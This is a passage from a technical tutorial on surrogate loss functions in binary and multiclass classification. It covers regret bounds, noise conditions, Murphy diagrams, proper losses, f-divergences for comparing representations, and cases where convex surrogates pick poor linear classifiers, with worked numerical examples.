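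Using the bound also requires knowing the lowest possible surrogate risk, which nobody knows on real data with noisy labels. A validation loss of 0.69 could be nearly optimal or far from it. Learning theory instead estimates the excess surrogate risk as the sum of two errors, one due to the finite sample and one due to the limited set of models. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, describe how to convert this sum into a bound on excess error. They contrast this with a cruder method, which uses the hinge risk itself as an upper bound on the error rate. With a single input at $\eta=0.6$, the lowest hinge risk is 0.8, so the crude method can never give a bound below 80%. The ψ bound gives the correct error rate of 40% when the excess hinge risk is zero.

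### Can the worst case happen?

Bartlett and colleagues proved that no larger function can replace ψ in the bound. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, one can choose a distribution and a model so that the excess error is exactly $\theta$ and the excess surrogate risk is as close to $\psi(\theta)$ as desired.

For a convex surrogate, the example can have $\eta=(1+\theta)/2$ at every input and a model that scores every input just below 0. With the exponential loss and $\eta=0.5995$, the excess surrogate risk is 0.02 and the excess error is 0.199, so the 0.20 in the table is attainable. But this requires that, at every input, the labels are close to random and the model is narrowly wrong.

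For non-convex losses, the worst case can require a mixture of inputs, which is why ψ is defined to be convex. In one of the paper's examples, the loss is 4 for margins at or below 0 and 0 for positive margins, except that it is 3 at a margin of −1 and 2 at a margin of 1. Here $\tilde\psi(\theta)$ is the smaller of $4\theta$ and $(5\theta+1)/2$, which is concave, and ψ is the straight line $3\theta$. Suppose that a third of the inputs have deterministic labels, which the model gets wrong with a margin of −1, and that the rest are equally likely to be positive or negative and have optimal scores. The excess error is 1/3 and the excess surrogate risk is 1. Using $\tilde\psi$ directly would give an incorrect lower bound of 4/3 on the excess surrogate risk.

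### Reversals within the bound

If two models have excess squared hinge risks of 0.01 and 0.02, either one can have the lower actual error. For example, let $\eta$ be 0.6 everywhere. The excess risk at an input with score $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 is then $(\alpha-0.2)^2$.

| Model | Scores | Excess surrogate risk | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 on three quarters of inputs, just below 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 0.05 |
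| Q | 0.34 on all inputs | 0.02 | 0 |
| S | 0.2 on half of inputs, just below 0 on the rest | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The surrogate correctly ranks P ahead of S but wrongly ranks P ahead of Q, whose scores all have the correct sign despite being too large.

Even when the bound is linear, a model with lower excess risk can have higher excess error. Under the hinge loss, a model with a score of 1 on 95% of these inputs and just below 0 on the rest has an excess risk of 0.01 and an excess error of 0.01. A model with a score of 0.9 everywhere has an excess risk of 0.02 and no excess error. To be sure which of two models has the lower error, one also needs a lower bound on the error of one of them.

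### Low label noise

The square-root losses give a weak bound on inputs where the label is almost a coin flip. Under the squared hinge, a wrong sign at $\theta=0.02$ adds 0.02 to the error but can add as little as 0.0004 to the surrogate risk, a fiftieth as much. At $\theta=0.5$ it adds 0.5 to the error and at least 0.25 to the surrogate risk, or half as much. The bound should therefore be better for data with few such inputs.

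In the simplest case, $\eta$ stays away from 1/2. If it is never between 0.25 and 0.75, for example, then $\theta$ is at least 0.5 everywhere. Since $\psi(\theta)/\theta$ never decreases as $\theta$ grows, the excess error is at most $0.5/\psi(0.5)$ times the excess surrogate risk, so the bound is now linear. For an excess surrogate risk of 0.02, the bound falls from 0.14 to 0.04 for the squared hinge, and from 0.20 to just under 0.08 for the logistic and exponential losses. When all labels are certain, $\theta$ is 1 everywhere and the factor for the logistic loss is $1/\ln 2$, as it was for the ten data points earlier.

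Real data usually have some inputs near 1/2. The Tsybakov noise condition limits how many, through an exponent $a$ between 0 and 1. In one of its forms, the share of inputs that a model decides wrongly is at most $c\,(R-R^*)^a$ for some constant $c$. With $a=0$ and $c=1$ this allows everything, and with $a=1$ it rules out a whole band around 1/2. For the squared hinge the consequence takes two lines. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared excess error is at most the share of wrong decisions times the average of $\theta^2$ over them, and that average is at most the excess surrogate risk $\varepsilon$. So $(R-R^*)^2\le c\,(R-R^*)^a\,\varepsilon$, which gives

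$$R-R^*\;\le\;(c\,\varepsilon)^{1/(2-a)}$$

The exponent rises from 1/2 at $a=0$ to 1 at $a=1$. The logistic and exponential losses have the same exponent with a larger constant. The exponent for the hinge loss doesn't improve, because its bound is already linear for any amount of noise.

*Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves a general version of this inequality that also covers more than two classes. The 2006 bound by Bartlett and colleagues has the same exponent but an additional factor of $2^{2/(2-a)}$, which lies between 2 and 4. For example, if $\eta$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $a$ is 1/2 and $c$ is $\sqrt2$, and an excess squared hinge risk of 0.02 gives an upper bound of 0.093. With the older factor, the bound would be 0.23, which is worse than the bound of 0.14 that requires no assumption about noise.

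The noise exponent can tighten the bound even if it is unknown during training. But anyone who quotes the tighter bound needs some reason to believe that the labels are as clean as it requires.

### Why smooth losses usually have a square-root rate

The squared hinge, exponential and logistic losses all have a ψ that behaves like $\theta^2$ near zero. The reason is their curvature at a margin of 0. At an input with $\eta=(1+\theta)/2$, the conditional risk of a small score $\alpha$ is approximately

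$$\phi(0)+\theta\,\phi'(0)\,\alpha+\tfrac12\phi''(0)\,\alpha^2$$

When $\theta$ is small, the downward slope is weak and the curvature soon stops the descent. The lowest point is at $\alpha=-\theta\phi'(0)/\phi''(0)$, and the drop from $\phi(0)$ to that point is

$$\psi(\theta)\approx\frac{\phi'(0)^2}{2\,\phi''(0)}\,\theta^2$$

This gives $\theta^2/2$ for the logistic and exponential losses and $\theta^2$ for the squared hinge, as in the table. It is also consistent with Bartlett and colleagues' observation that flatter losses have better bounds.

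Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* that ψ lies between two constant multiples of $\theta^2$ for small $\theta$ if the convex surrogate is twice continuously differentiable, with a downward slope and positive curvature at 0. They extended the result to multi-class cross-entropy. Frongillo and Waggoner had shown in 2021 that such losses can give no better than a square-root bound, while calibrated convex losses that are piecewise linear, like the hinge loss, have a linear bound. The usual smooth losses all share the same rate, so it can't be used to choose between them. Zhong instead compares them by quantities that depend on the hypothesis class.

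The theorem applies only to losses with positive curvature at 0. The sigmoid loss is smooth but has zero curvature there, so it can have $\psi(\theta)=\theta$, the same as the hinge loss. However, it isn't convex.

### Smooth convex losses with a linear bound

Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* that a convex loss can be both smooth and linear in this sense, which many researchers had believed impossible. Their recipe starts from a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, builds the target criterion into it, and works for any target with finitely many possible predictions. The resulting loss also recovers the class probabilities. With $K$ classes, though, each gradient requires solving a small optimisation problem, which takes on the order of $K\ln K$ operations.

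Mohri and Zhong's linear-core losses have an explicit formula. The loss is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1, and smooth curves continue it on both sides with matching slopes. With logistic curves it is

$$\phi(m)=\begin{cases}2+2\ln(1+e^{-1-m}) & m<-1\\ 1+2\ln 2-m & -1\le m\le 1\\ 2\ln(1+e^{1-m}) & m>1\end{cases}$$

The straight part of the hinge loss is enough for a linear bound. At a score of 1, the conditional risk is $\phi(0)-\theta$, so $H$ is at most $\phi(0)-\theta$ and $\psi(\theta)$ is at least $\theta$. The shape of any curved parts doesn't matter, so a hinge loss with its corner at 1 rounded off would also have a linear bound, as long as the rounding stayed away from 0.

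For the logistic version one can work out ψ exactly. When $\eta$ is above 1/2, the best score is $1+\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, so this loss recovers the probability too, and

$$\psi(\theta)=\theta+2\,\psi_{\text{logistic}}(\theta)$$

An excess surrogate risk of 0.02 then bounds the excess error by slightly less than 0.02.

The bound depends on the width of the straight part. If it runs from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, the first term becomes $\tau\theta$ and ψ is roughly $\tau\theta+\theta^2$. For an excess surrogate risk of 0.02, the bound on excess error is 0.10 at $\tau=0.1$ and approaches 0.14 as $\tau$ goes to zero. The linear term dominates only for excess errors below about $\tau$. Mohri and Zhong computed excess surrogate risk and excess error for a single input with $\eta$ slightly above 1/2. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the linear-core losses had a slope of 1 and the logistic loss a slope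 of 1/2. With $\tau=0.00001$, the linear-core curve followed the logistic one, as expected from the formula for errors well above $\tau$.

Mohri and Zhong also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, after corrupting some of the training labels, mostly those of ambiguous pictures. With 20% noise, test accuracy was 84.2% for a linear-core loss and 83.2% for cross-entropy. With 40% noise it was 75.5% against 72.9%, and with 60% noise 39.9% against 37.5%. They attribute the gain to the constant slope of their loss near the decision boundary, which gives mislabeled examples less influence. The hinge loss also has a constant slope there, but the experiment compared the linear-core loss only with cross-entropy and a noise-resistant variant of cross-entropy. The results therefore don't show whether combining smoothness with a linear bound helped.

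The largest reported gains are in speed, on tasks where the output is a sequence of labels. A network tagging words with 4,000 possible tags reached 83% accuracy in 4.5 seconds with a linear-core loss and in 78.4 seconds with a conditional random field, a standard method whose computation grows with the square of the number of tags. Mohri and Zhong had inflated the tag set to 4,000 for this test, and ordinary English tagging uses far fewer. The speed comes from sampling a few label sequences at each step instead of accounting for all of them, rather than from the linear bound. Sampling is also necessary because the exact linear-core loss over all sequences is generally intractable, whereas the conditional random field can compute its loss exactly.

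Another drawback of the logistic version is that its curvature jumps at margins of −1 and 1, so it is only once continuously differentiable. Optimisers that rely on a continuous second derivative would require different curves on the two sides.

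## Find out whether a ranking depends on the loss chosen

Even when a regret bound holds, the model with the lower surrogate risk can be worse under the target criterion. But sometimes one model is better under every loss a user could reasonably care about. For models that output probabilities, a single plot shows whether this is the case.

### Proper losses as mixtures of decisions

Suppose that gritting a road costs $2,000 and prevents any damage from ice, while ice on an ungritted road causes $10,000 of damage. Gritting is worthwhile when the probability of ice is above 0.2. Gritting a road that stays dry wastes $2,000, and failing to grit one that ices over costs $8,000 more than gritting it would have. As fractions of the $10,000 damage, a false alarm costs 0.2 and a miss costs 0.8.

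In general, a decision with threshold $c$ has a cost of $c$ for a false alarm and $1-c$ for a miss. If a model states the probability $q$ for the label +1, and the user acts when $q$ is above $c$, the loss is

$$\ell_c(y,q)=\begin{cases} c & \text{if } y=-1 \text{ and } q>c\\ 1-c & \text{if } y=+1 \text{ and } q\le c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At $c=1/2$ both mistakes cost 1/2, so the average loss is half the error rate.

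Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a way of comparing forecasters that has all such decisions and all proper losses as special cases. Reid and Williamson give the result in the following form. Every proper loss that is zero for a perfect forecast is a weighted sum of threshold losses,

$$\ell(y,q)=\int_0^1 \ell_c(y,q)\,w(c)\,dc$$

where the weight function $w$ is never negative. The weight at $c$ is minus the second derivative of $H$, the lowest conditional risk, so a loss has weight wherever its $H$ bends.

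Log loss, also called cross-entropy, has the weight $1/(c(1-c))$. To check this, take an input with the label +1. A model that assigns +1 a probability of $q$ misclassifies the input at every threshold $c$ from $q$ to 1, and each error adds a loss of $1-c$ before weighting. Multiplying by the weight gives $1/c$, and the integral of $1/c$ from $q$ to 1 is $-\ln q$, which is the log loss.

The last two columns of the table give the weight as a multiple of the weight at $c=0.5$.

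| Loss | Weight $w(c)$ | at $c=0.1$ | at $c=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | all at $c=1/2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | constant | 1 | 1 |
| Log | $\frac{1}{c(1-c)}$ | 2.8 | 25 |
| Exponential | $\frac{1}{2[c(1-c)]^{3/2}}$ | 4.6 | 127 |

The hinge loss is missing because its best score doesn't determine a probability.

In Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), a work of philosophy, the weights describe the decisions a person expects to face. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.3 may later have to decide whether to take an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet. Averaging the losses from the decisions that might come up gives a proper loss, and people who expect different decisions should use different losses. On this reading, log loss suits someone for whom a lot depends on telling a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001, while the error rate suits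 someone whose decisions all depend on whether the probability is above 1/2.

Convexity limits how closely a proper loss can imitate the error rate. Reid and Williamson found the closest proper loss among those convex in the stated probability, and its weight at 0 and at 1 is still half its weight at 1/2.

### One curve for each model

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposes plotting a model's average threshold loss against the threshold $c$, in what it calls a Murphy diagram. The difference between two models' average losses under any proper loss is the difference between their curves, multiplied by $w(c)$ and added up over all thresholds. So if one model's curve is nowhere higher than the other's, that model is at least as good under every proper loss. If its curve is higher at some threshold, the other model is better under the loss for that threshold,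 which is itself proper.

On a finite test set, only a finite number of thresholds need checking. No decision changes between two neighbouring stated probabilities, so each curve is a straight line there, and two straight lines only need comparing at their ends.

In the example of ten data points from the beginning, model A gave the true label a probability of 0.9 on nine points and 0.001 on the tenth, while model B gave it 0.6 on six points and 0.4 on four. Suppose all ten labels are +1, so that every mistake is a miss.

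| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Contribution to the gap in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.4 | $0.1(1-c)$ | 0 | 0.599 in favour of B |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | $0.1(1-c)$ | $0.4(1-c)$ | 0.122 in favour of A |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | $0.1(1-c)$ | $1-c$ | 0.365 in favour of A |

Outside these ranges the curves coincide. The contributions add up to 0.113 in favour of B, the same cross-entropy gap as before. A has the lower loss at every threshold between 0.4 and 0.9, including 1/2. B's lead comes entirely from thresholds below 0.4, so someone who never acts on probabilities that small has no reason to prefer B. Well over a third of the lead comes from thresholds below 0.01.

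Curves from a small test set can also cross by chance. Ehm and colleagues draw confidence bands around the difference between two curves, but the bands are valid only for one threshold at a time. Barendse and Patton (2021), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, test a family of losses at once, including the family behind Murphy diagrams. In their simulations the tests work well at realistic sample sizes, while existing methods become unreliable as the number of losses compared grows.

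### Two sources of information

Model A in the last example was badly overconfident on one point, but curves can cross even when both models are as good as their information allows. Suppose the two labels are equally common and a classifier can use one of two sources of information.

- Source A always gives a moderately strong hint. After seeing it, the probability $\eta$ of the label +1 is either 0.8 or 0.2, each half the time.
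- Source B reveals the label half the time. Otherwise it gives no information, so $\eta$ is 0.5.

Each model outputs the true $\eta$ given its source, or the best score if the loss takes a score, so its risk is the average of $H(\eta)$.

| Measure | Source A | Source B | Lower for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.25 | A |
| Hinge | 0.40 | 0.50 | A |
| Log | 0.500 | 0.347 | B |
| Squared | 0.64 | 0.50 | B |
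| Exponential | 0.80 | 0.50 | B |

For thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, the model with source A acts on one hint and not on the other. Its average loss is $0.5\times0.2c+0.5\times0.2(1-c)$, a constant 0.1. Below 0.2 it always acts, so its loss is $c/2$, and above 0.8 it never acts, so its loss is $(1-c)/2$. The model with source B makes mistakes only when the source is silent, and its loss is $\min(c,1-c)/4$.

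The curves cross at 0.4 and 0.6. Source A is better between those thresholds, by at most 0.025, and source B is better at all the others. Under log loss, the middle range contributes 0.010 in favour of A, and the rest contributes 0.164 in favour of B. The error rate depends on a single threshold, which happens to be where A's lead is greatest.

Which source to use depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When both are equally bad, source A is the right choice, and someone who chose by log loss would make 25% more mistakes. If missing a +1 is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and source B has the lower average loss, at 0.025 compared with 0.05 for source A.

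### When all proper losses agree

Ehm and colleagues describe some conditions under which one forecast is sure to beat another under every proper loss. The simplest is that, at every input, the first forecast's probability lies between the second's and the true $\eta$. A forecast leads to the wrong decision only at thresholds between its probability and $\eta$, so the second forecast goes wrong at every threshold where the first does.

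Another condition comes from a theorem by Holzmann and Eulert, which Ehm and colleagues cite. If two forecasters both state the true probability given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows, the better-informed one wins under every proper loss. Neither source A nor source B has all of the other's information, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Patton shows in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that all proper losses rank two forecasters the same way if one forecaster's information includes the other's, both models have the correct form, and neither has errors in its estimated parameters. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the loss, and Patton argues that in many realistic settings it usually does. The disagreement is between rankings by expected loss, so a larger test set doesn't remove it.

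A model is misspecified if its form can't match the truth, and this alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.3 at every input, model U always predicts 0.1, and model V always predicts 0.55. Neither model uses any information about the input.

| Measure | Model U | Model V | Lower for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.30 | 0.70 | U |
| Squared error of the probability | 0.250 | 0.273 | U |
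| Log loss | 0.765 | 0.738 | V |

U's probability is closer to 0.3, and U predicts the more likely label. But U makes wrong decisions at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3, which log loss weights heavily, while V makes them between 0.3 and 0.55. Log loss therefore ranks V first, even though V's predicted label is wrong more than twice as often as U's.

Estimation error can also make a ranking depend on the loss. In one of Patton's simulations, each value of a series depends on the previous five. A model with five lags has the correct form, but it has more parameters to estimate than a model with two lags, and there are only 36 observations. The five-lag model does better under squared error and similar losses, and the two-lag model does better under losses that treat over- and under-prediction very differently. All of these losses are lowest in expectation when the forecast is the true mean,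 which for mean forecasts is the counterpart of being proper.

Patton also compares real forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, Federal Reserve staff forecasts beat those from a survey of professional forecasters, which beat those from a survey of consumers. The order changes under some losses that penalise errors in one direction more heavily.

The choice of loss affects fitting as well as ranking. Patton fits a straight line to data in which the outcome is the square of the input plus noise. When the input has mean 1 and variance 1, least squares gives a slope of 2, while two other losses from the same family give slopes of 1 and 4. If the model were correctly specified, all of them would recover the same parameters. Patton therefore recommends telling forecasters in advance which loss they will be scored on, since asking for "the mean" or "the probability" isn't specific enough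 when every available model is somewhat wrong.

There may be no proper loss that is always the best surrogate for the error rate. Reid and Williamson constructed two proper losses and two problems with a restricted set of models. Which loss gives the lower error rate when minimised depends on the problem. They conjecture that no convex proper loss is best on every problem.

### Comparing representations

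Choosing between sources A and B is an example of choosing a representation, the simpler form to which a system often reduces an input before classifying it. A representation might be a few selected features or the few bits that a remote sensor can send. The best representation is the one on which the best possible classifier makes the fewest mistakes, but people usually compare representations using a surrogate.

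Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences*, worked out when this gives the right answer. For each value $z$ of the representation, let $\mu(z)$ be the probability that $z$ occurs together with the label +1, and $\pi(z)$ the probability that it occurs together with −1. The lowest surrogate risk that any classifier can reach on this representation is

$$R_\phi=\sum_z \inf_\alpha\big(\phi(\alpha)\,\mu(z)+\phi(-\alpha)\,\pi(z)\big)=-\sum_z \pi(z)\,f\!\left(\frac{\mu(z)}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

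where $f(u)=-\inf_\alpha(\phi(-\alpha)+\phi(\alpha)u)$ is a convex function. A sum of this form is called an f-divergence, and it measures how far apart two distributions are. Ranking representations by their lowest surrogate risk therefore means ranking them by how well they separate the two classes, and each loss has its own measure of separation.

| Loss | Divergence | Lowest risk | Source A | Source B |
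|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | variational distance $V$ | $\frac12(1-V)$ | $V=0.6$ | $V=0.5$ |
| Hinge | variational distance $V$ | $1-V$ | $V=0.6$ | $V=0.5$ |
| Squared | triangular discrimination $\Delta$ | $1-\Delta$ | $\Delta=0.36$ | $\Delta=0.50$ |
| Exponential | Hellinger distance $h$ | $1-2h^2$ | $h^2=0.10$ | $h^2=0.25$ |
| Logistic | capacitory discrimination $C$ | $\ln 2-C$ | $C=0.193$ | $C=0.347$ |

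The variational distance is the sum of $|\mu(z)-\pi(z)|$ over all $z$. It is the divergence for both the hinge loss and the zero-one loss, so the lowest hinge risk is exactly twice the lowest error rate on every representation. (Nguyen and colleagues assume that no value of $z$ rules out a label completely, which source B violates. If its revelations were only 99.9% reliable, all the rankings would stay the same.)

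Nguyen and colleagues call two losses universally equivalent if their lowest risks rank every pair of representations in the same order, for every data distribution. They proved that this holds exactly when

$$f_1(u)=c\,f_2(u)+a\,u+b$$

for some constants with $c>0$. It is easy to see that this condition is sufficient. In the divergence, the term $au$ adds up to $a$ times the overall share of +1 labels, and $b$ adds up to $b$ times the share of −1 labels. Both sums are the same for every representation, so they don't affect the ranking.

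No weaker condition is enough, which can be seen by treating a representation as a lottery over values of $\eta$. Source A is a lottery between 0.8 and 0.2, and source B is a lottery between 0, 0.5 and 1. The average of $\eta$ is always the overall share of +1 labels, and a loss ranks the lotteries by their average $H$. If the $H$ of one loss isn't a rescaled copy of the other's plus a linear term, the two losses rank some pair of lotteries differently. Since the second derivative of a linear term is zero, the condition also means that the threshold weights $-H''$ must be proportional.

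For the zero-one loss, $H$ is $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, which is two straight lines that meet at $\eta = 1/2$. The hinge loss has twice this $H$. The logistic and exponential losses are classification-calibrated, but their $H$ is curved everywhere, so they rank some representations differently from the error rate.

Few convex losses are universally equivalent to the zero-one loss. By the construction of Nguyen and colleagues, the only decreasing ones, up to rescaling, are the hinge loss and variants that rise more steeply at margins below −1. The sigmoid loss is also equivalent, because it has the same $H$ as the hinge loss, but it isn't convex.

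Even a linear regret bound does not guarantee that a loss ranks sources as the target criterion does. Mohri and Zhong's linear-core loss with logistic curves has such a bound, but its $H$ is the sum of the hinge loss's $H$ and twice the logistic loss's $H$. Its lowest risks are therefore 1.40 for source A and 1.19 for source B, so it too ranks B first.

### Learning the representation and the classifier together

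Universal equivalence matters most when training determines the representation. If a system can use either source A or source B, and training minimises cross-entropy over both the source and the classifier, the system will select source B given enough data. Its error rate will approach 0.25, although 0.20 was possible. More data won't correct this, because source B has the lower cross-entropy.

The excess hinge risk has two parts. The first is the gap in hinge risk between the classifier and the best classifier on the same representation, which is at least the corresponding gap in error by the linear bound for the hinge loss. The second is the gap between this representation and the best available one, which is exactly twice the corresponding gap in error. The total excess hinge risk is therefore at least the total excess error, measured against the best combination of representation and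 classifier that the system could have chosen. Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for every convex calibrated loss with the right divergence. They also show that no loss outside the universally equivalent group gives consistent joint training for every distribution and every set of representations.

They also use the threshold idea to show what still holds for the other losses. By a theorem that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, one representation has the lower optimal risk under every loss exactly when it has the lower error rate for every mix of the two labels. So if a representation has the lower optimal risk under some surrogate, it also has the lower error rate for at least one mix. For example, source B has the lower optimal risk under log loss. If only 30% of labels were +1 and the sources worked as before, the lowest error rate would be 0.20 with source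 A and 0.15 with source B. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is of limited use, because the data at hand may have a different mix.

### More than two classes

Duchi, Khosravi and Ruan (2016), in *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk*, extended the theory to any number of classes. Let $p$ be the list of class probabilities at an input, and let $H_1(p)$ and $H_2(p)$ be the lowest conditional risks under two losses. If both losses are bounded below, they are universally equivalent exactly when

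$$H_1(p)=a\,H_2(p)+b\cdot p+c$$

for all $p$, with a positive number $a$, a fixed list of numbers $b$ and a constant $c$. The affine term $b\cdot p+c$ is harmless for the same reason as before. Averaged over the data, it depends only on how common each class is.

The zero-one loss has $H(p)=1-\max_j p_j$, which depends only on the probability of the most likely class. Cross-entropy has $H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$, the Shannon entropy, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose three classes are equally common. One representation always rules out one class and leaves the other two equally likely. Another always gives one class a probability of 0.55 and the others 0.225 each.

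| Lowest risk | Rules out one class | Favours one class |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Hinge with scores summing to zero | 1.50 | 1.35 |

Cross-entropy gives a much better score to the representation that rules out a class, even though that representation leads to more mistakes. The hinge loss in the table adds up $\max(0,1+\alpha_j)$ over the wrong classes $j$ and requires the scores $\alpha_j$ to sum to zero. With $k$ classes, its $H$ is $k$ times that of the zero-one loss, so the two are universally equivalent. Duchi and colleagues also construct a convex loss that looks quite different but has exactly the same $H$ as the zero-one loss.

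In *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification*, Tan and Zhang (2020) found more convex losses of this kind and proved a regret bound for every loss that has the same $H$ as the zero-one loss. They note, however, that the multiclass hinge losses of Weston and Watkins and of Crammer and Singer aren't even classification-calibrated, so a loss called "hinge" doesn't necessarily have such a bound.

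### Choosing features by cross-entropy

The lowest cross-entropy achievable with a set of features equals the entropy of the label minus the mutual information between the features and the label. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label, measured by entropy, from knowing the features. Choosing features by cross-entropy therefore means choosing those with the most mutual information, but some of that information may never change a decision.

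For example, suppose that 30% of a lender's borrowers default and that the lender can buy one of two kinds of data. Employment records divide the borrowers into two equal groups, with default rates of 10% and 50%. Payment histories divide them into a quarter with a default rate of 60% and three quarters with a default rate of 20%.

| Lowest risk | No data | Employment records | Payment histories |
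|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Hinge | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.544 |

Cross-entropy ranks the employment records above the payment histories, but only the payment histories change any predictions. With the employment records, neither group has a default rate above 50%, so predicting "no default" for everyone is still optimal and the error rate doesn't fall.

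Cross-entropy can still be a good guide for this lender, and the error rate would have been a poor target. A lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, so it might refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 0.2. At that threshold, the average loss is 0.09 with employment records and 0.14 with payment histories. The two curves cross at 0.4, and employment records are better for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4.

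Some comparisons do not depend on the loss. Duchi and colleagues show that a representation that preserves every distinction another makes is at least as good under every loss. Adding a feature therefore cannot raise the lowest achievable risk, although with limited data it can make the trained model worse. Conflicts between losses arise when each alternative preserves something the other discards, as with two different sets of ten features or two ways of compressing an image to the same size.

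The problem is easy to avoid when there are only a few candidate representations. One can train a classifier on each with cross-entropy, then compare their error rates on held-out data, or their Murphy curves if the misclassification costs are uncertain. This works because the loss used for comparison, unlike the one used for training, doesn't have to be easy to minimise. The problem is harder to avoid when training itself searches through a vast number of representations, because the surrogate then rules out most of them before anyone can measure their error rates.

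### Optimised risks and actual models

Universal equivalence concerns the lowest risk achievable with each representation. As in the earlier examples, the hinge loss can still misrank two models whose scores aren't optimal, even when they use different representations.

The best hinge scores with source A are 1 and −1, but suppose that training stops early, when the model's scores are only 0.3 and −0.3. The signs are correct, so the error rate is still 0.20, but the hinge risk is 0.82 instead of 0.40. A fully trained model with source B has a hinge risk of 0.50 and an error rate of 0.25, so the hinge loss ranks it first despite its higher error rate. The source A model's scores would have to reach about 0.83 in size for the hinge loss to rank the two models correctly.

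## Check the models that training can actually choose from

Classification calibration guarantees a good classifier if the model can give every input its own best score. A linear model uses the same few weights for all inputs, so raising the score at one input changes the scores at others. Training finds the weights with the lowest average surrogate loss, but calibration doesn't guarantee that the resulting classifier makes few mistakes.

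### A line that is wrong 90% of the time

Ben-David and colleagues show how bad the compromise can be with a data set that has a single feature $x$. With one choice of numbers, it looks like this:

- 5% of the examples are at $x=-1$ and have the label +1.
- 45% are at $x=-0.05$ and have the label −1.
- 45% are at $x=0.05$ and have the label +1.
- 5% are at $x=1$ and have the label −1.

The labels are certain, so a model that could choose any score at each position would make no mistakes. A linear model $wx+b$ changes sign only once, so at best it predicts +1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, which is wrong for the two outer groups, or 10% of the examples.

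Now train with a convex calibrated surrogate $\phi$. Reflecting the data around zero and swapping the labels gives the same data set, so $b$ and $-b$ have the same risk, and by convexity $b=0$ is at least as good as either. The outer groups then have a margin of $-w$ and the inner groups a margin of $0.05w$, so the risk is

$$R_\phi(w)=0.1\,\phi(-w)+0.9\,\phi(0.05w)$$

The slope of the risk at $w=0$ is $\phi'(0)\,(0.045-0.1)=-0.055\,\phi'(0)$. Since $\phi'(0)$ is negative for every convex calibrated loss, this slope is positive, so the minimum is at a negative weight. A line with a negative weight gets the outer groups right and the inner groups wrong, for an error rate of 90%, the highest any line can have on this data.

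| Weight $w$ | Error rate | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2.100 | 2.282 | 44.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.055 | 0.733 | 1.21 |
| −1 | 90% | 0.945 | 0.678 | 0.99 |

The hinge loss has its minimum at exactly $w=-1$, the logistic loss near $w=-1.2$, and the squared loss near $w=-0.54$. All three lines have an error rate of 90%.

The outer examples have more influence than the inner ones because they are 20 times as far from zero, so a change in the weight moves their margins 20 times as much. This more than makes up for their being a ninth as common. If the inner groups were further out than 1/9, the slope would have the opposite sign, and minimizing any of these losses would give a line with 10% error. If the outer groups make up a share $\nu$ of the data, the surrogate fails whenever the inner groups are closer to zero than $\nu/(1-\nu)$. So however small $\nu$ is, there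 is a data set of this kind where the best line has error $\nu$ but minimizing the surrogate gives a line with error $1-\nu$.

### Guarantees that assume a margin

The example needs most of the data to be close to the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues therefore ask what a surrogate can guarantee if some line classifies most examples correctly and is not close to them. They assume that inputs have length at most 1 and that a linear model with weights of length at most $B$ has a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction $\nu$ of the examples. The examples that meet this margin are at least $1/B$ from the boundary.

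For the hinge loss, the model with the lowest surrogate risk has an error rate of at most $(B+1)\nu$. The good model has zero hinge loss wherever its margin is at least 1, and at most $B+1$ elsewhere, so its hinge risk is at most $(B+1)\nu$. The trained model's hinge risk is no higher, and its error rate is at most its hinge risk. In the example above, $B=20$ and $\nu=0.1$, so the bound is 2.1 and guarantees nothing. With the same $B$, guaranteeing an error rate below 10% would require $\nu$ below about 0.5%.

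They also prove that no convex loss can have a worst case better than half of this, up to a cap of 1/2. The hinge loss comes close to that limit on a data set with three groups. 1% of the examples are at $x=-1$ with the label +1, 10% are at −0.05 with the label −1, and 89% are at 0.05 with the label +1. The line $20x$ is wrong only on the first group, but its loss of 21 there gives it a hinge risk of 0.21. Predicting +1 everywhere with a score of 1 has a risk of 0.20, the lowest any line can reach. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore selects a constant answer that is wrong 10% of the time over a line that is wrong 1% of the time. The logistic loss does slightly worse here because its best line gets both small groups wrong.

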